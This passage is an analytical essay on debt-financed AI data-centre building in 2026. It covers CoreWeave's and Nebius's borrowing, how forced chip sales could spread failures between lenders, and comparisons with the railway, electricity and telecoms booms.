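Gensler's complaint that lenders "loaned too much money, too fast" is clearly right about the speed, but whether they lent too much is harder to say. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt that the Fed counted. Most of those companies can probably repay it. The complaint fits the weaker borrowers much better, but a good part of their borrowing is private, so the Fed's figures don't show how much they owe.

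Some investors were already cautious in late 2025. The Star's *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025) reports that Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management had bought none of the latest AI-linked bonds and told Reuters he wanted to see data centres open on time, on budget and with enough demand. By October 2026 lenders were charging more for the risk. AFP reports that Meta had offered interest of more than 7% a year and that riskier data-centre companies had paid more than 9%.

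### How this differs from 2008

Gensler expects less damage than in 2008, but the size of the debt does not by itself prove him right. The risky "subprime" mortgages behind that crisis totaled about $1.3 trillion in 2007, not much more than the public AI debt that the Fed counted, although the economy was then less than half its present size in dollars. Losses on those mortgages became a worldwide crisis because banks had borrowed heavily and had to repay the money soon, and because people knew little about who was in trouble.

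Banks' leverage, or use of borrowed money to invest, is much safer now than before the 2008 crisis. Some large investment banks then held about $30 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, so a 3 or 4% fall in the value of the assets could wipe out that capital. Banks now report capital close to historical highs, and household debt is below its historical median relative to GDP. Business debt has been falling slowly relative to GDP but is still in the top quarter of its historical range.

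Hedge funds are the main exception, with leverage at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. Barr was less concerned about direct losses on AI debt than about these funds having to sell quickly in a falling market, which would push prices down further and force more sales. The big banks lend to the funds, so they could bear some of the losses.

Short-term funding was the weakest point in 2008. Banks and their off-balance-sheet vehicles had paid for long-term mortgages with loans they had to renew every few weeks or even nightly. When lenders refused to renew them, the borrowers had to sell whatever they could. The big AI borrowers, by contrast, mostly have years to repay, and in February Google sold a 100-year bond. Lenders that finance chips are moving to shorter loans that the borrower repays gradually, according to Khaleej Times, which leaves less debt outstanding as the chips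 age.

AI borrowers can still run out of lenders, but more slowly. Moody's has warned that weaker companies may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Some private credit funds are already limiting how much money their investors can withdraw. These limits prevent a sudden rush of asset sales, but a fund that is paying out withdrawals has little left to lend when an old loan comes due.

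The two booms are most alike in their lack of transparency. Gomes (2026) criticized this in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, and the November report only partly addressed the problem. The Fed now has totals for seven large companies and the biggest banks, but it can't fully measure private lending. Barr warned that investors may sell more heavily in a panic if they don't know where the risk lies. That happened in 2008, when banks stopped trusting one another partly because nobody could tell which of them held the worst mortgages.

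AI debt should be somewhat easier to trace because most of the money to repay it comes from a few large companies rather than millions of households. But trouble at one of those companies could hurt many lenders at once.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in CNews' *ФРС США* (2026) that data-centre construction was also less than half the size of the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005. Based on the 2026 figures, Gensler has good reason to expect a milder crisis than in 2008, mainly because banks have more capital and borrowers have more time.

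But Gensler's forecast runs to November 2028, and the debt is still growing. AFP reports that Goldman Sachs expects the technology industry to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027. If most of that is new money for AI, the public debt could roughly double in a year, and the largest companies would have less spare cash to rescue anyone else.

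## Would neocloud failures spread?

Gensler and Yardeni both expect some neoclouds to go bankrupt. Those failures would cost shareholders and lenders a lot of money but do little to the wider economy unless they also damaged other firms connected to the neoclouds. How likely that is depends on how neoclouds borrow and what makes them fail.

### How a neocloud works

A deal at CoreWeave usually goes like this:

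1. A customer such as Meta agrees to rent computing power for several years, and often pays part of the price in advance.

2. CoreWeave sets up a separate company for the deal. That company borrows against the contract and the chips, and draws the money as the chips arrive.

3. CoreWeave installs the chips in a data centre, which it often rents from someone else.

4. The customer's payments go into the deal's own account. The lender takes what it is due, and CoreWeave gets the rest.

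5. The separate company repays the loan in instalments, before newer chips make the old ones nearly worthless.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed seven of these loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that lenders paid for 60 to 90% of the equipment. CoreWeave has to pay for the rest.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $700 million of the price at 9% for five years. It has to pay its lender about $180 million a year. If the chips bring in $400 million a year in rent and cost $150 million to run, that leaves $250 million, and the owners keep $70 million after paying the lender. Over five years they get back $350 million on the $300 million they put in, a return of about 5% a year. This is less than the lender earns, so the owners do well only if the chips keep earning after the loan is repaid. If rents fell by 18%, the chips would no longer earn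 enough to pay the lender, because electricity and staff would cost as much as before.

CoreWeave does not yet make a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, each dollar of revenue came with about 38 cents of running costs, 23 cents of interest and 52 cents of depreciation, a total of $1.13. That total leaves out some costs, such as staff pay in shares. Including all costs, CoreWeave (2026) reported a net loss of $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion. Revenue nearly tripled in a year, but the interest bill grew just as fast, so interest still took 23 cents of each dollar. The company's forecasts imply about the same share for the fourth quarter.

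Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, estimates that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2 to 3% on the money invested in it, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% on its debt. The comparison is a little unfair because much of the money is in sites that have not opened. CoreWeave's forecast implies an adjusted operating profit of about $800 million in the fourth quarter. That would be an annual return of about 6% on its September debt and equity, a big improvement but still below the interest rate on its debt.

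### What can go wrong

Construction delays have caused the most trouble so far. A chip in an unfinished data centre earns nothing while it ages and its owner pays interest. In 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue and capital expenditure forecasts for the year because a data-centre developer fell behind schedule, Fortune (2025) reported. The affected customer accepted a later delivery, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

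Nebius and IREN, two smaller neoclouds, had delays in the autumn of 2026. The operator of Nebius's New Jersey site shut down temporary power sooner than expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*, and Microsoft asked IREN for a network upgrade after IREN handed over a site. Microsoft abandoned a British data-centre deal with another neocloud, Nscale, after a lack of power delayed the site, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*.

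Chip rents are rising now, so falling rents are a danger for later. CoreWeave raised its prices 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. It told investors that rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips had risen 30 to 50% in three months, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

A long contract would protect CoreWeave if rents fell, but some loans now run longer than the contracts. In August CoreWeave took a $2.6 billion loan for about five years against contracts that average about three. If rents are low when those contracts end, it will have to pay the last instalments from whatever the chips can earn then. ITPro's *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* quotes a prediction by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI computing will grow too slowly for most providers to recover their costs before new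 chips replace current ones.

A neocloud can also lose a customer. Two customers provided 77% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. CoreWeave now has more large customers, but Meta has committed $35 billion and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Those two commitments equal more than two-fifths of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog, although CoreWeave has already delivered some of what they cover.

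Meta can almost certainly pay, whereas OpenAI's ability to pay depends on much faster growth. CoreWeave's managers say more than 75% of the capital expenditure they have committed to through 2027 is for investment-grade companies and other business customers (Toyo Keizai, *エヌビディアも出資するAIクラウドのコアウィーブが｢無担保社債に頼らない資金計画｣を提示 売上高は2.7倍に急成長*, 2026). If so, AI labs account for less than a quarter of that spending.

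### The debts CoreWeave must repay in 2027

CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, including $10.6 billion due within a year. It had $4.1 billion of cash that it could spend freely, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). Its position is better than it looks from these figures, because customers' payments under existing contracts will repay many of the loans.

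The debts outside those deals are the greater worry. Cape Fear Advisors put CoreWeave's principal due in 2027 at $11.0 billion, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier, and estimated that 43 to 62% of it lies outside the deal loans. CoreWeave's parent company would have to find that $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion itself, plus the interest on its bonds and its share of the cost of new equipment.

CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said that at current yields the parent company would sell no more unsecured debt, which gives lenders no claim on particular assets, through 2027. He expected the parent to borrow less than $5 billion in that time. But CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and more than half of the increase, $14.5 billion, came from unsecured notes, which the parent would stop selling under this plan.

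Customers are supposed to fill much of the gap, and CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. This money is cheap, but CoreWeave will later have to supply computing that customers have already partly paid for. Goldman Sachs estimated that CoreWeave needed another $22.9 billion if customers prepaid a fifth of their contracts, and $36.7 billion if they prepaid nothing. The research firm Bernstein thought it needed $76 billion to deliver its existing backlog. This wide range suggests that outsiders have little idea how much CoreWeave will have to borrow.

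Trouble in one deal could also spread within CoreWeave. The parent company guarantees nearly all of the loans tied to its customer deals, so if a customer stopped paying, the lender could demand money from the parent. The main exception is an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, which has no such guarantee. Under one of the loan agreements, the instalments stay the same even if a customer negotiates a lower price, unless the lenders agree to reduce them.

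Investors have changed their minds about this several times. CoreWeave's shares reached $183 in June 2025 and closed at $48.73 on 10 November 2026, just before the third-quarter results. They jumped 25% to $60.77 the next day, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later* (2026). By 3 December they had fallen to $54.62.

### Nebius and its customers' money

Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, is much smaller than CoreWeave but plans to build almost as much in 2027. The table draws on both companies' results and on analysts' forecasts for CoreWeave.

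| Third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Cash from operations | $2.0 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Cash spent on property and equipment | $9.4 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Future revenue under contract | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Capital expenditure expected in 2027 | about $46 billion | $40–45 billion |

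Nebius lost far less money than CoreWeave, but it spent more than seven times its quarterly revenue on building (Nebius, 2026). It relies heavily on customer prepayments, and expects $10 billion of them in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026). On third-quarter deals that met its criteria, prepayments covered the full cost of the equipment and buildings, compared with 50–60% in the second quarter.

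A customer who pays for a data centre in advance takes over much of the lender's risk. If Nebius failed to deliver, the customer might never get its money back, but no bank would have a bad loan on that deal. Prepayments at CoreWeave and Nebius therefore shift some of the risk of neocloud failures from lenders to tech companies.

Nebius still borrows, and raised $5.75 billion of debt in the third quarter, according to ABC Money's *Nebius Q3 2026 earnings beat forecasts, shares still fall 9%* (2026). Prepayments, loans against contracts and its own cash should cover 75 to 85% of its 2027 spending, which would leave $6 billion to $11 billion to raise elsewhere. On 12 November, when Nebius announced higher spending and late deliveries, its shares fell by as much as 23% in early trading, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre y dispara su previsión* (2026).

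### Did credit really close?

In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. SpaceX would benefit if he were right, because its AI unit competes with neoclouds for customers and chips. The unit had quarterly revenue of $7.6 billion, mostly from renting computing power to Anthropic, Google and others, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*.

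Musk gave no figures on lending, and he exaggerated SpaceX's progress on its own financing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts 'Guppy-Level Death' for Cloud Rivals* reports that he said the company had closed its $40 billion financing, but that a regulatory filing the next day showed a binding commitment for a lease that was not yet final.

CoreWeave's bonds give his claim some support. All three main rating agencies rate the company below investment grade, or junk. On 10 November its 2030 bonds yielded 15.2%, and insuring its debt against default for five years cost 11.35% of the insured amount each year, according to CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts*. On the same assumptions as for Oracle, that price implies about a 60% chance of default within five years, though this is probably an overestimate.

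But CoreWeave could still borrow against a good contract. In early December it sold a six-year, $4.35 billion loan that drew more than $10 billion in orders, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The table compares this loan with CoreWeave's earlier 2026 loans, using CoreWeave's announcements and The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*.

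| Loan | Amount | Customers behind it | Interest above the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two companies rated below investment grade | 4.5 points |
| August | $2.6 billion | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies | 5.5 points |
| December | $4.35 billion | Meta | 3 points |

A neocloud's borrowing cost depends mostly on who its customer is. Borrowing against a Meta contract cost CoreWeave only 0.75 percentage points more in December than in March, even though its 2032 bonds had fallen to 71.75 cents on the dollar in late November, a price that signals distress. The bonds rose to 79.25 cents on 3 December.

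Musk was therefore wrong about CoreWeave's secured borrowing, but closer to the truth about unsecured debt, which CoreWeave considers too expensive. We also can't infer much from the December loan about smaller neoclouds, because most of them don't have a contract with Meta to offer lenders. Yardeni's hope that bond investors will reject only weak projects looks better supported than Musk's claim that they have rejected nearly everyone.

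### No wave of bankruptcies yet

No major neocloud appears to have defaulted by early December 2026, and the widely predicted mergers had not begun on any significant scale. But several companies had trouble raising money from shareholders. In October the Australian neocloud Firmus cancelled its plan to go public, and shares in South Korea's Elice fell more than 30% after their stock-market debut. Nscale wanted a valuation of $30 billion, but a group of investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion.

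Nvidia has come closest to rescuing neoclouds. It bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in 2026 and has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing power until April 2032. It has also supported other neoclouds with easier credit terms and $20 billion of leases, according to The Information, as cited by Asianet Newsable. This help may have kept some weak companies in business.

Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, and industry executives told The Information that only seven to ten would survive. Many of the others may sell themselves rather than go bankrupt. Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik* (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects mergers to absorb at least three weakened neoclouds. It also cites an ABI Research forecast that the number of neocloud data centres will rise from 696 in 2026 to 2,247 in 2035, so most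 of the companies could disappear while the industry grows.

### How one forced sale leads to another

A forced asset sale can hurt companies that have no dealings with the seller. Suppose neoclouds A, B and C each own $1 billion of chips and have borrowed $700 million, $550 million and $500 million against them. Resale values then fall by 40%, leaving each company with chips worth $600 million.

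A's collateral no longer covers its loan, so its lender demands cash. A would have to pay $100 million just to bring the loan down to the value of the chips, or $280 million to restore the original ratio of 70%. It doesn't have the money, and the lender seizes the chips and sells them. If each such sale lowers resale prices by another 10%, A's lender gets $540 million and loses $160 million. B and C then look like this:

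| | Loan | Collateral after the first fall: $600 million | After A's chips are sold: $540 million | After B's chips are sold: $486 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $700 million | $100 million short | sold | sold |
| B | $550 million | $50 million to spare | $10 million short | sold |
| C | $500 million | $100 million to spare | $40 million to spare | $14 million short |

B and C borrowed more cautiously than A, and both would have been safe if A's lender had kept the chips. The chain of failures depends on each sale lowering the price by 10%. If there were many buyers and each sale lowered the price by only 1%, only A would fail.

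*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why buyers may be scarce. The companies that can make the best use of a specialised asset are usually the seller's competitors. When the whole industry is in trouble, they are short of money too and can't easily borrow. The asset may then go to an outsider, who needs specialists to run it and bids low for fear of paying too much. So the price can fall well below what the asset would earn in its best use. The amount a company can safely borrow therefore depends partly on how much its competitors owe.

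Neoclouds fit this description fairly well, since most of them own similar chips and have borrowed heavily. But the hyperscalers also know how to use GPUs, and they have much more money. However, they lack electricity. According to Business Insider's sources, Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses in October because it had nowhere to plug them in. A company in that position has little use for a neocloud's chips alone, though it might pay well for a working data centre with power. Lenders to half-built sites therefore have more to fear from a forced sale than lenders to finished ones.

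CoreWeave's loans would not set off such a chain as quickly as in the example, because the example compares the loan with the chips' resale price. The tests that Cape Fear Advisors describes use the customer's expected payments or the chips' cost after depreciation. Lower resale prices would hurt CoreWeave more gradually. Buyers of cheap second-hand chips could charge lower rents, reducing what CoreWeave earned on new contracts, and lenders would offer less money against its next purchase.

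### How far the damage could go

Neoclouds are small compared with their largest customers. CoreWeave and Nebius together expect to spend about $65 billion in 2026, roughly 8% of what the five biggest spenders plan to spend. If both stopped building, their suppliers would suffer a serious loss, but it would be much smaller than the hyperscalers' increase in spending that year.

The best contracts would probably also survive a bankruptcy. Meta would still want the computing power it had ordered, and CoreWeave's lenders would want Meta's payments, so both would have reason to keep the machines running under a new operator. The hyperscalers barely reacted to the neoclouds' bad October. SemiAnalysis expects new data-centre capacity outside China to roughly double in 2027, mostly because of the hyperscalers, and builders have already started three-quarters of the projects.

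Trouble can also spread through share prices before anyone defaults. The slump in CoreWeave's shares set off a wider loss of confidence in AI companies, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). When CoreWeave's results beat expectations, shares in other neoclouds, Nvidia and memory-chip makers also rose. Investors evidently treat CoreWeave as a guide to the whole industry, so its bankruptcy could make borrowing harder even for neoclouds that were paying their debts on time.

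Some neoclouds also depend on the same customers. In 2026, Anthropic, which already rents from CoreWeave, committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). If Anthropic had to cut its spending, all three could lose revenue at once. Meta has large contracts with both CoreWeave and Nebius, but it is a much safer customer.

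There is less evidence on shared lenders. The Japanese bank MUFG helped arrange all four of CoreWeave's 2026 loans in the table, which total $18.55 billion, and Morgan Stanley helped arrange three. Banks that arrange loans usually sell much of them to other investors, so arranging these loans doesn't show how much either bank would lose. Insurers and asset managers took part in the March loan, and if they lost money on CoreWeave, they might lend less to its competitors.

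Nvidia has ties to most of the companies in trouble. It owns 9.3% of Nebius, has invested in CoreWeave, Nscale and Firmus, and sells chips to the industry. It has also promised to buy CoreWeave's spare capacity and given guarantees to lenders, commitments that would cost it most in a slump. Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, warns that if demand slowed, chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all take losses at once.

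How far the damage spreads depends largely on why the neoclouds fail. If they fail because they borrowed too much or built too slowly while demand stayed strong, larger companies will want their data centres and customers, and the losses should fall mostly on their own investors. If they fail because demand has stopped growing, as Gensler expects, the likely buyers will have spare capacity of their own. The hyperscalers would probably be cutting back too, and a cut of only a tenth by the five biggest would reduce spending by about $80 billion a year, more than CoreWeave and Nebius together plan to spend in 2026.

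## What earlier technology booms show

Gensler has little direct evidence that demand for AI is about to level off, so he relies on three precedents: the railways, electricity and the internet. A recession came at about the time each boom ended. But the booms differed greatly in size, corporate borrowing and the damage that followed, and the electricity boom did little to cause its recession.

### Railways, 1873

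The American railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book about the crash that followed, puts railway building at an average of about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s (*I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, 2026). At the peak in the early 1870s, companies spent $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP.

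Gensler's figure of 6 or 7% therefore looks too high. Ahamed's numbers imply a GDP of a little over $8 billion, so companies would have had to spend roughly $500 million to $575 million a year to reach that share. GDP estimates for the 1870s are rough, but probably not rough enough to explain the difference. Gensler may have been thinking of Britain, where railway investment reached 7% of GDP in the 1840s, according to the newsletter apersai.

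His figure for AI also looks high, probably because it includes spending outside the US. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that the US accounts for just over 80% of the $800 billion in worldwide AI spending, and that this US share equals about 2% of US GDP. With both corrections, AI spending is about two-fifths of the railway peak, close to the proportion Gensler's figures give.

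Railway companies sold bonds to pay for more than three-quarters of construction, because the stock market was still small. Many then earned too little to pay the interest because they had built competing lines side by side or laid track through thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. European investors, who had supplied much of the money, had become reluctant to invest after France and Prussia went to war in 1870.

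The boom ended with the failure of Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker. He had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, and builders had laid less than a third of the track. Cooke kept the project going with his bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. One of his partners complained in 1872 that this was cruel to the depositors, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed.

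Financial History (2023) reports that shares fell 25% and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Within two years a third of all railway bonds had stopped paying interest. According to Bunk's extract from a Smithsonian Magazine article, 121 railways failed and 18,000 other businesses went bankrupt. Builders laid about 7,500 miles of track a year before the crash, but only 1,600 in 1875.

The NBER dates the recession from October 1873 to March 1879, the longest in its records. It may have been milder than its length suggests. Prices fell through most of the 1870s, so sales and incomes in dollars shrank more than output did. The economist Joseph Davis, who reconstructed American industrial production for the period, dated the industrial slump to 1873–75.

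The railways did a lot to cause this recession. Cotter (2016), in *Essays on Finance and Real Activity during the U.S. National Banking Period*, found that railway failures made the crisis worse for the rest of the economy, and that railways with government land grants were more likely to fail. Cotter (2021), in *Off the Rails*, traced part of the damage to local banks, which lost deposits and lent less after railways defaulted, even though the railways had sold bonds instead of borrowing from banks.

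The war in Europe and the great fires in Chicago and Boston also strained the banks. The longer record suggests a link between railway investment and depressions but doesn't settle how much the railways caused them. Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, found that waves of railway investment between the 1870s and the 1930s coincided with the most severe American depressions. However, railway investment peaked at the same time as business in general or somewhat later. If the railways had usually started the depressions, their investment would probably have fallen first, although Ulmer's five-year averages blur the timing.

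### Electricity, 1929

Electricity is Gensler's weakest example. Power companies spent somewhat less than 1% of GDP a year on construction in the late 1920s, when cars and housing were booming too. The wildest speculation was in utility holding companies, which owned shares in local power companies and often in other holding companies. Each holding company could borrow against the shares it owned in the companies below it.

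Suppose a power company earns $6 million a year and owes $4.5 million of that to its bondholders and preferred shareholders, who are paid a fixed amount. A holding company owns all the ordinary shares, so it gets the remaining $1.5 million, from which it pays $1 million of interest on its own debt. If the power company's earnings fall by 10%, it can still pay everyone it owes, but the holding company gets only $900,000 and can't pay all its interest.

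Many holding companies failed in roughly this way. The best-known was Middle West Utilities, run by the Chicago businessman Samuel Insull. His group had pledged shares as security for bank loans, and Middle West failed in April 1932 after share prices collapsed. Fifty-three holding companies with about $1.7 billion of securities had gone bankrupt by 1936, but most of the power companies they controlled kept running.

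CoreWeave's parent company is also paid last, and it is more exposed than the holding company in the example because it has guaranteed nearly all of the loans tied to its customer deals.

The Great Depression cut American output by more than a quarter and left about a quarter of workers unemployed. It began in August 1929, more than two and a half years before Insull's company failed. Few historians consider electricity the main cause, and the influence ran mostly the other way, with the Depression helping to end the electricity boom. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), blamed the Federal Reserve for letting the money supply shrink by about a third as banks failed. Barry Eichengreen, in *Golden Fetters* (1992), blamed the gold standard, which stopped governments from responding and spread the slump between countries.

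The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* supports Gensler's warning. It concludes that the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania, the electrification boom and the dot-com boom each led to an economy-wide recession when investment reversed. The claim about electrification is easier to defend if the term includes everything Americans were building and buying in the 1920s, but then the boom is no longer an example of one technology causing a recession.

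*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that investment in the other things needed to make use of electricity lagged behind the technology itself. It suggests that AI's productivity gains may likewise arrive only after companies reorganise their work. Such a delay would be bad for a neocloud with a five-year loan, because the debt could come due before the gains arrive.

### The internet and telecoms, 2000

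During the internet boom, investors bid up the shares of young internet companies, many of which had never made a profit, and telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Total American investment in information technology (IT) rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000, by Ahamed's figures. Telecoms companies raised their yearly capital expenditure during the boom from $47 billion to $121 billion, or about 1.2% of GDP.

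The builders expected internet traffic to double every 100 days, according to The Globe and Mail, but it was doubling about once a year. At the rate they expected, traffic would have grown nearly 2,000-fold in three years instead of eightfold. In 2002 telecoms companies were using only 2.7% of their fibre-optic lines. This is the best historical support for Gensler's idea of a plateau, because the industry collapsed while demand was still growing very fast, though more slowly than the builders had assumed.

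The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the S&P 500 fell 49%. Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told Congress in 2002 that the telecoms industry had about $1 trillion of debt. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt that January. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

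Equipment makers had also lent money to their customers, much as Nvidia supports neoclouds today. Lucent, the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. When the customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and the orders.

The recession lasted from March to November 2001 and was mild. Output fell by less than 1% from its peak, and for 2001 as a whole it was about 1% higher than in 2000. Employers cut about 1.6 million jobs during the recession and another million or so over the next two years. Unemployment rose from 4.3% in March 2001 to 5.5% in November and 6.3% in mid-2003. The economist Jared Bernstein described this on Connecticut Public (2025) as a rise of "a couple of points", and thought it much less serious than the damage from the housing bubble.

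The dot-com boom caused a recession more directly than the electricity boom did. Companies cut spending on equipment and software, while households kept buying homes and cars. But the Federal Reserve had also raised its interest rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt an economy that was already shrinking.

Most of the biggest telecoms bankruptcies came after the recession had ended, and a few came near its end. They can help explain why jobs recovered so slowly, but not why the recession began. If AI follows the same course, the economy could weaken before many neoclouds fail.

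### The three booms and AI

| | Railways | Electricity | Internet and telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment at its peak | nearly 5% of GDP | under 1% | nearly 5% for all IT, of which telecoms about 1.2% | about 2% in 2026, and rising |
| Role of debt | bonds paid for over three-quarters | heavy, with extra borrowing by holding companies | light at internet companies, heavy at telecoms companies | perhaps a fifth to three-fifths of the cost |
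| What ended it | investors stopped buying bonds, and Cooke's bank failed | the Depression | share prices fell, and traffic grew more slowly than forecast | has not ended |
| Downturn | 1873–79, the longest US recession | 1929–33, output down by more than a quarter | March to November 2001, output down by less than 1% | none so far |
| Did the boom cause it? | in large part | hardly | mostly | |

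The 5% for the internet years makes AI look too small because it also covers ordinary office computers and software. The increase during the boom, about 2 percentage points of GDP, is a fairer comparison. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that AI investment had risen by only half as much, to about 1% of GDP. But its data end in mid-2025, and spending has roughly doubled since, so the two booms are now about the same size. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve's November report said that the current pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms boom.

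Gensler claims that growth in demand levels off and investment then falls. Investment fell in all three precedents, but demand growth clearly levelled off first only in the telecoms boom. The railways had built too much, but they stopped building when investors would no longer buy their bonds. An AI slump could begin in the same way, even if the number of people using AI does not fall.

### Bubbles, credit and crashes

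Three examples are too few to show how often booms end badly or why some busts do much more harm than others. *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, studied the damage using share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. It counted a bubble when prices, adjusted for inflation, rose unusually far above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. It then compared bubbles that came with rapid growth in lending to those that did not.

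When a bubble burst after a credit boom, the recession tended to be deeper and the recovery slower than after other bubbles, and a financial crisis was more likely. Housing bubbles with a credit boom did the most harm, and share-price bubbles without one did much less. When share prices fall, owners who didn't borrow to buy their shares are poorer, but they don't owe anyone the money they lost. A borrower whose assets fall in value still owes the whole loan, and if the borrower defaults, the lender has less to lend to others.

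By this standard AI looks like one of the milder cases, because the wider American economy is not in a credit boom. But the paper measured credit by bank lending, and AI companies have borrowed mostly through bonds and private funds. The railways of the 1870s relied on bonds too, and their defaults still hurt the banks. The finding therefore supports Gensler's concern about lenders more than his forecast of a recession, at least while the rest of the economy borrows moderately.

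*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, measured how often steep rises in share prices end in crashes. The Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama had argued that nobody can reliably predict the end of a bubble. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, or 53%, prices then fell by 40% or more within two years.

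Crashes were more likely after steeper rises. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about 20% of the time, and those that had beaten it by 150 points crashed about 80% of the time. Yet Fama was partly right, because average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low. Shares that did not crash often kept rising, and even those that did crash had usually risen further first. Several of the 40 cases happened at the same time, as in the late 1990s, so they provide less evidence than 40 separate booms would.

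By December 2026 chip shares had fallen far enough to count as a crash by this definition. Whether the earlier rise was steep enough to qualify depends on the dates chosen. A severe crash in one industry has not yet brought a recession. The paper covered only share prices, not the effects on the wider economy.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a paper by BIS researchers, models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions. Each invests more than makes sense for the group because the prize for winning is so large. Based on figures from company accounts and announced deals, the model implies that the industry is investing about 50% more than would be efficient, and up to three times the efficient amount if customers buy little more when prices fall. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and debt makes the losses worse.

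This explains well why sensible managers might overbuild together, and it would apply to railway companies that laid competing lines. It is weaker as a forecast because the size of the overinvestment depends on assumptions about who wins and how customers respond to prices, and nobody knows either yet.

### The booms that people forget

Gensler chose his examples because they ended badly, and the BIS's four precedents have the same selection bias. People remember crashes like the one in 1873 better than investment booms that slowly faded, so any list drawn from memory will make booms look more dangerous than they are.

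The longer list of general-purpose technologies that Gensler mentioned to EconoFact would not solve the problem. It would include only technologies that changed the whole economy, and most spread over decades in which recessions would have happened anyway. By the NBER's dates, the US was in recession for nearly half the time between 1854 and 1919, so almost any nineteenth-century boom ended close to a recession.

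Aldasoro and his co-authors offer a less selective comparison. Alongside AI they looked at six large investment booms since the 1970s, and only one of them, the American technology boom of the 1990s, was about a new technology spreading through the economy. Three of the six ended at about the time a recession began:

| Investment boom | Years | Recession soon after it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| US oil | 1974–81 | Yes, though very high interest rates were the main cause |
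| Japanese commercial property | 1984–91 | Yes |
| US technology | 1994–2000 | Yes |
| Canadian oil | 2004–12 | No |
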